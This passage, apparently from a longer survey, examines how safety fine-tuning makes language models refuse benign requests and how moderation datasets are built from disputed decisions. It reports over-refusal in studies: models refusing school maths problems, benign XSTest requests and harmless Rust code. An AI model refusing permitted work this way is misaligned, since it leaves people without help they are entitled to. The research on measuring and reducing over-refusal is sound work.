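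The model trained on the generic set also did suspiciously badly, refusing 96% of school maths problems after seeing 22,000 examples of ordinary instructions with answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama 3 model on a similar mixture, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts. That model still complied with between 59% and 94% of benign requests that looked harmful, depending on the test. The weights that Xue and colleagues gave to harmful and benign examples may have suited the generic set poorly. When they used reinforcement learning instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the generic set caused no refusals of maths problems, although the matched set still did better on benign requests that resembled harmful ones.

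A better test of matching compares benign examples made in the same way but with different degrees of similarity to the harmful prompts. The model over-refused less when the benign examples were closer to the harmful ones. It refused 21% of Koala requests with the closest matches, 55% with the second-level rewrites, and 60% with the third-level rewrites, about as many as with the generic set. However, the model also let through more harmful requests with the closest matches, 8% compared with about 4% with the rewrites.

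### Stock refusals in the responses

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found a different cause in the responses. In a typical training response, the model opens with a stock refusal, such as an apology and a statement that it can't help, and then explains why. Kim and Kim kept the prompts fixed and changed the responses. They fine-tuned base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts.

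The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with two kinds of request. The first two columns of figures cover benign requests that resemble harmful ones, and the last two cover harmful requests.

| Response to harmful prompts in training | XSTest, benign | OKTest, benign | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
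| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |

Removing the stock refusal raised compliance with benign requests from about 40% to between 60% and 71%. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly on one test and stayed the same on the other. On four harder tests that included disguised harmful requests, the model complied 20% of the time without the stock refusal and 21% with it.

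The neutral opening "Thank you for asking!" contains no refusal, yet it caused nearly as much over-refusal as the stock refusal did. A fixed opening probably lets the model reduce its training loss just by recognising that a prompt belongs to the safety data, which it can do from superficial features. An explanation that names the requested action is harder to produce from those features alone, because it depends on what the prompt asks for. Varying the refusals made the opening less predictable and reduced over-refusal somewhat.

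This account still depends on a cue in the prompt, as Kim and Kim's experiment with single words shows. For each of five risky words, including "shoot" and "steal", they trained a model with the stock refusal added only to responses whose prompts contained that word. Each model's compliance with benign requests containing its word was 6 to 24 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on reasons alone. For "shoot", compliance fell from 88% to 72%, while the models trained with stock refusals for other words still complied with at least 88% of the "shoot" requests.

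The evidence for some words is weaker. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the refusals accompanied other words. Only the remaining 6 points are specific to "money", and they represent just three requests, since each test had 50.

The two accounts are largely compatible. The choice of prompts determines which harmless features coincide with refusals, and the form of the response affects how readily the model relies on them. Stock refusals can't be the whole cause, because the model trained only on reasons still failed to comply with 29% of the benign XSTest requests. Changing the responses while keeping the prompts fixed made a large difference, so the choice of prompts can't be the whole cause either. Nobody has yet varied both in the same experiment, so their relative importance is unknown.

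### Why training spreads from one prompt to another

Lu and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which covers both cues and stock refusals. One training step on a harmful prompt *x* with a refusal *y* also changes the chance that the model will give the same refusal to another prompt *x*′. They approximate this change as

ΔP(*y* | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*),

where *K* measures how similarly the model's outputs on the two prompts respond to changes in its parameters. If *K* is large, teaching the model to refuse one prompt teaches it to refuse the other.

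They estimated *K* for 25 harmful prompts, 25 benign prompts that looked harmful and 25 ordinary prompts. The first two groups were very similar by this measure, and ordinary safety training did not make them less similar. A model trained only on refusals can't learn to distinguish two groups of prompts if every refusal of one makes it more likely to refuse the other.

Examples of compliance train a model to refuse less, but Lu and colleagues got only modest results from adding 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to their training data. With Qwen2.5-7B, compliance rose from 34% to 53% on OR-Bench but changed by only 2 or 3 points on three other tests that shared no prompts with the training data. With Llama 3, compliance rose by no more than 2 points on any of the four tests.

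Either of two differences could explain why Lu and colleagues' 250 examples had a weaker effect than Xue and colleagues' 248. The 248 examples came from the same harmful prompts the model was learning to refuse, while Lu and colleagues took their benign and harmful prompts from different collections. The 250 examples also made up only about 1% of the training data, whereas the 248 were the entire benign set.

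Lu and colleagues got better results from the same 250 prompts by using them in an extra training stage before safety training. In this stage, they trained the model to give harmful and harmless prompts that look alike different internal representations, which lowered *K* between them. After the usual safety training, Llama 3 complied with 85% of benign OR-Bench requests, compared with 59% without the extra stage. Its responses to harmful requests were safe 91% of the time, down from 93%. These results support their explanation. The extra stage also slightly lowered the model's scores on most general-knowledge tests.

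### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Matched examples are most informative when they differ from harmful prompts only in what makes those prompts harmful. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, built such examples for political persuasion. They wanted a model that would refuse to write manipulative propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election. They used a language model to turn each harmful training prompt into two variants on the same topic, one harmful and one benign.

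They first tested training without benign examples. After training on harmful political prompts paired with refusals, Qwen3-8B refused 85% of new harmful political prompts, up from 9%. Its rate of unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, even though XSTest is not about political persuasion.

Benign data from another model reduced this spread. In a comparison with nearly the same benign prompts, the trained model refused 15% of safe XSTest prompts when the responses came from an outside source, and 5% when they came from Qwen3-8B itself and had passed a check for compliance. This is further evidence that the choice of prompts is only part of the problem, although the check could account for some of the difference.

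The researchers then added about 5,000 benign variants from the pairs and tested the model on 1,539 held-out pairs. Its refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on the benign prompts and from 91.9% to 87.7% on the harmful ones. In 1,000 such pairs, the model would answer about 288 more benign prompts and fail to refuse about 42 more harmful ones.

By the same rough check, the odds of refusing a harmful prompt rose from about 23 times the odds of refusing a benign one to 165 times. The benign variants therefore made the model better at telling the two apart, whereas Gupta and colleagues' attack-like benign prompts at best restored that ability. Those prompts had the general form of an attack but did not match particular harmful prompts in topic, which may be why they achieved less.

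The size of the improvement is less certain. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, so the model may have partly learned how that generator phrases benign requests. The researchers kept the two sets of source prompts separate but did not fully check for near-duplicates. They also tested the pairs on only one topic, and political questions that people write in their own words may be harder to classify.

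Their data also had a gap among the harmful prompts. To get refusals for training, they instructed the model to refuse each harmful prompt and kept only responses that a classifier accepted as refusals. Making one attempt per prompt silently removed 8,009 prompts, or 20% of the total. These may well have been the hardest, since the model had failed to refuse them even when told to. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 prompts without a refusal. When developers rely on a model to produce the correct responses for a dataset of its own failures, the dataset can therefore lose some of the worst failures.

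## Datasets built from disputed decisions

Moderation teams can find hard cases without a red team, because their ordinary work produces disputed decisions. Two reviewers may label the same message differently, a user may appeal, several models may give conflicting answers, or an unsure staff member may escalate the case to a specialist. Such cases show where the rules are hard to apply, so they seem like good training data, but the dataset also depends on who noticed a problem and who bothered to complain.

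### Disagreement between reviewers

Suppose three reviewers independently label all 10,000 of the chat service's messages from the text alone. Each calls a borderline message harmful with probability 0.2 and mislabels a plain one with probability 0.01. All three agree on a borderline message with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%, and on a plain one with probability 0.99³ + 0.01³, or about 97%. The company collects every message they disagree on.

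| Group | Messages | Chance of a dispute | Disputed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 900 | 48% | 432 |
| Plainly benign | 9,000 | 3% | 267 |
| Plainly harmful | 100 | 3% | 3 |
| All | 10,000 | 7% | 702 |

Borderline messages are 9% of the traffic and 62% of the disputed set. The other 38% are slips on plain cases, which are unlikely on any one message, but there are 9,100 plain messages. Adding reviewers would raise that share if a single dissenting vote counted as a dispute. With ten reviewers, the set would then contain about 803 borderline messages and 870 slips. Requiring at least two dissenting votes out of ten would leave about 562 borderline messages and 39 slips.

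A majority vote corrects nearly all the slips. It doesn't settle the borderline messages, because their text doesn't show which ones are harmful, so about 86 of the 432 are harmful regardless of how the reviewers voted. Selecting disputed messages also changes the majority labels, since most reviewers vote "harmful" on 10% of all borderline messages but on 20% of the disputed ones.

The set also leaves out 461 borderline messages that all three reviewers called benign. About 92 of these are harmful, and looking for disagreement between reviewers will never find them.

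### Appeals from one side

Now suppose a single reviewer decides each case, removing 180 borderline messages and leaving 720 up. In each group, one in five messages is harmful. Senders know what they meant, so they appeal 60% of the removals of harmless messages but only 20% of the removals of harmful ones. Recipients report 60% of the harmful messages left up and 5% of the harmless ones. A second review then labels all the disputed messages correctly.

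| Source of borderline messages | Harmless | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders' appeals | 86 | 7 | 8% |
| Recipients' reports | 29 | 86 | 75% |
| Both | 115 | 94 | 45% |

The true share is 20%. A classifier trained only on senders' appeals would learn to pass too much, and one trained only on recipients' reports would learn to flag too much. Collecting both appeals and reports doesn't restore the true share, because people complain more often when they have a good case, so selection depends on the label. If the company kept only the decisions it reversed, the appeals would all be harmless and the reports all harmful.

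These appeal rates are invented, but real disputes do come from both sides. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews social media decisions under the Digital Services Act. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), 44% of eligible disputes in the year to March 2026 were about restoring an account, 16% were about restoring the user's own content, and 39% were about getting a platform to remove content. On hate speech, the Centre found that 55% of the 77 removed posts it reviewed had broken the platform's rules, compared with 70% of the 1,433 posts it reviewed that platforms had left up. These figures don't show what a classifier trained on either group would learn, and the two groups of posts probably differed in other ways too.

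In 72% of about 10,300 decisions, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content, so the recorded outcome was not a judgement about the content. Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which somebody had looked at the content. Developers who wanted to use these outcomes as labels would have to drop the defaults, which would leave fewer than 150 decisions on account suspensions, from more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

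A reversal rate doesn't estimate how often moderators are wrong, because it leaves out every decision that nobody appealed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

### The argument from litigation

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) offers an explanation of why disputes might collect near a boundary without anyone choosing them for that reason. It places each case on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the case's position with some error. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chances exceeds the defendant's by enough to justify the extra cost of a trial (Klerman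 and Lee, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*). Suppose the plaintiff's estimate of the position is one standard deviation more favorable to the plaintiff than the defendant's. If the plaintiff places the case exactly at the standard, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees a 16% chance, so a trial is likely. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations short of the standard, the figures are about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. Trials therefore consist largely of close cases, and as the estimates become more accurate, plaintiffs' success rate approaches 50% whatever the standard is. The argument assumes independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, equal stakes for both sides, and a settlement whenever one would suit both.

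Klerman and Lee consider it well established that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, but find only modest support for the 50% prediction. Tried cases are not always the close ones. In one study of medical malpractice claims, 10% of claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others.

Content moderation fits the litigation model poorly. Submitting a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe is free, and users and platforms don't usually negotiate a settlement first, so nothing filters out the clear-cut cases. The claim that moderation appeals cluster near the boundary of a rule is inferred from litigation, and the reversal rates can't confirm it.

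### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some decisions determine whether anyone can find out if they were right. For example, a judge can learn whether a defendant will return to court only by granting bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show why it is hard to compare an algorithm with the people whose decisions produced its data. Medicine has a similar problem when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that evaluating a model only on patients with known labels can substantially misstate its performance on the patients it is meant for.

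D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the problem in lending. Repayment records show who was right when loan officers approved an applicant whom an AI system would have refused, but there are no such records when the officers refused someone the system would have approved. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are in this second group. If all of them would have repaid, these cases lower the system's error rate by 10 percentage points relative to the officers'. If all of them would have defaulted, they raise it by 10. The data alone can't narrow this 20-point range.

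D'Amour explains that a randomised trial can measure how AI advice changes loan officers' error rate, even though nobody sees whether the refused applicants would have repaid. If the AI system decides alone, the trial can only narrow the range of its possible error rates.

A company that blocks messages before delivery faces the same problem, because it never learns whether a blocked message would have hurt anyone. An appeal provides a second opinion about the message but doesn't reveal the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for sample selection often fail here, even if the data include everything the experts knew. One likely reason is that reweighting needs observed outcomes, and there are none for a kind of message that moderators always block.

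It may be impossible to establish the right label for some cases. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studied predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where some patients' labels were unknowable and several ways of filling them in were equally defensible. Models that performed about equally well on patients with known labels could make very different predictions for the rest. Similarly, a moderation classifier's accuracy on settled cases may not show whether the company chose a sensible rule for labelling disputed ones.

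### Training on ambiguous examples

The best-known evidence for training on ambiguous cases comes from *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), which used a language model, RoBERTa-large, to map four datasets. Examples were easy to learn if the probability of the correct answer stayed high throughout training, hard to learn if it stayed low, and ambiguous if it fluctuated. The paper introduced this kind of map, which Karamcheti and colleagues later used to find collective outliers.

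They then retrained the model on selected thirds of each dataset. The table shows accuracy for WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the model must work out which of two people or things fills a blank. The second test, WSC, is a separate collection that tests a similar skill.

| Training examples | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
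| Third with the highest average probability | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hardest third to learn | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the examples worked better than training on the full dataset for WSC, and nearly as well for WinoGrande. On a question-answering task, accuracy on adversarial questions was 83.9% with the ambiguous third and 81.7% with all the data. But choosing these examples required labels for the whole dataset, so the method doesn't save labelling.

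Models trained on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or on smaller ambiguous subsets, did no better than guessing, although random subsets of similar size worked until they shrank to 1% of the dataset. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples made training succeed, and the resulting model did better on WinoGrande than one trained on a random 17%. Replacing too many lowered accuracy again.

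These results don't transfer directly to disputed moderation decisions, because "ambiguous" here describes the model's behaviour during training, not disagreement between people. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the two on SNLI, a dataset in which several people had labelled each test example. People tended to disagree about examples to which the model gave a low average probability. After accounting for that average, the amount of fluctuation was of little further use in predicting human disagreement. Many disputed cases may therefore be closer to the hard-to-learn group, where label errors are also common. When two of the researchers relabelled a sample of the SNLI examples that a simple detector had flagged as mislabelled, they judged 76% to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones.

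It is also uncertain whether people disagree most near a classifier's decision boundary. *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels* (2016) used annotators' disagreement to improve simulated learners but left this question open.

Other researchers keep the disagreement instead of choosing a single label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that machine learning has long assumed one true label per example and that removing disagreement is common. Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, used active learning to decide which examples were worth having several people label, and needed at least 24% fewer annotations on average.

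Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, gave a model a separate output for each annotator. On two datasets, it performed about as well as a model trained on everyone's labels while saving 70% of the annotation budget. Separate outputs could help a moderation team distinguish a reviewer who made one mistake from one who consistently reads a certain kind of joke as a threat.

Experiments support the need for easy examples in commonsense reasoning, but for harm classifiers that need is only an inference. A moderation team could easily test it by mixing a random sample of ordinary traffic into the disputed set.

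### Scenarios on which models diverge

Developers can also look for disagreement between models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used it in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave.

Zhang and colleagues started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. For example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. To make the choices harder, they also had each request rewritten to favour one value or the other. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

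Twelve models from four companies answered each request. Claude 4 Opus scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The disagreement score was the standard deviation across models for each value, whichever was larger. Zhang and colleagues kept scenarios with a score of at least 1.5, which requires at least two models to differ by 3 points or more. They also removed near-duplicates.

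They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. They flagged an answer if most of the three judge models rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column in the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model flagged | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
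| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The second row is unsurprising, because more varied answers are more likely to include a bad one even if the rules are clear. The last row is stronger evidence. With clear rules, more varied answers should also be more likely to include a good one, yet all five models failed more often. Some of these scenarios exposed contradictions between rules. For example, if a request had a legitimate research use but also carried some risk, helping could break a safety rule and refusing could break the rule to assume good intentions.

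The exact rates are uncertain because the judges often disagreed. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% while o3 flagged 36%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to vague wording in the specification. In one case, the judges disagreed about whether a science curriculum broke the rule on factual accuracy by leaving out evolution at a parent's request.

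Disagreement also showed that the rules lacked detail. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges passed all the answers because the specification doesn't say which kind of refusal is better. Other scenarios showed over-refusal. For example, models declined to write harmless code because it used the "unsafe" feature of the Rust programming language.

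This method can't find mistakes that all the models share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the paper counts as a breach of the specification's rule on presenting any point of view. The scenarios also under-represented serious biological and chemical risks, because the models that wrote them often refused to write about those risks. The study gives direct evidence that disagreement helps find faulty rules, but it didn't test whether training on the disputed scenarios improves a model.

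### Cases that change the rules

Clear cases can't settle where a boundary should be. In the four-group example, more labels from the far ends of the line would not have narrowed the choice of threshold. A disputed case can narrow it if someone with the authority to interpret the rule decides the case and explains why.

The Oversight Board reviews disputed content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) records 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, so the decided cases can't be a fair sample of moderation. They can still reveal gaps in the rules. In a 2022 case about a post showing the sexual assault of a woman in India, the Board recommended an exception for posts that raise awareness of such abuse, if they contain no nudity and meet other criteria. Over three months from December 2024, more than 15,000 pieces of content met the new criteria, including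 some that Meta would previously have removed.

One disputed case led to a rule that covered thousands of others. The rule is probably more useful for a training set than the case itself, because developers can use it to relabel a random sample of similar messages. This is an inference, since the Board's figures show the effect on moderation decisions, not on a classifier.

Meta applies the exception only to escalated posts, so an ordinary reviewer who removes a post and a specialist who later restores it may both be following the rules. A training set that combines their decisions without recording who made them would give the same post two contradictory labels.
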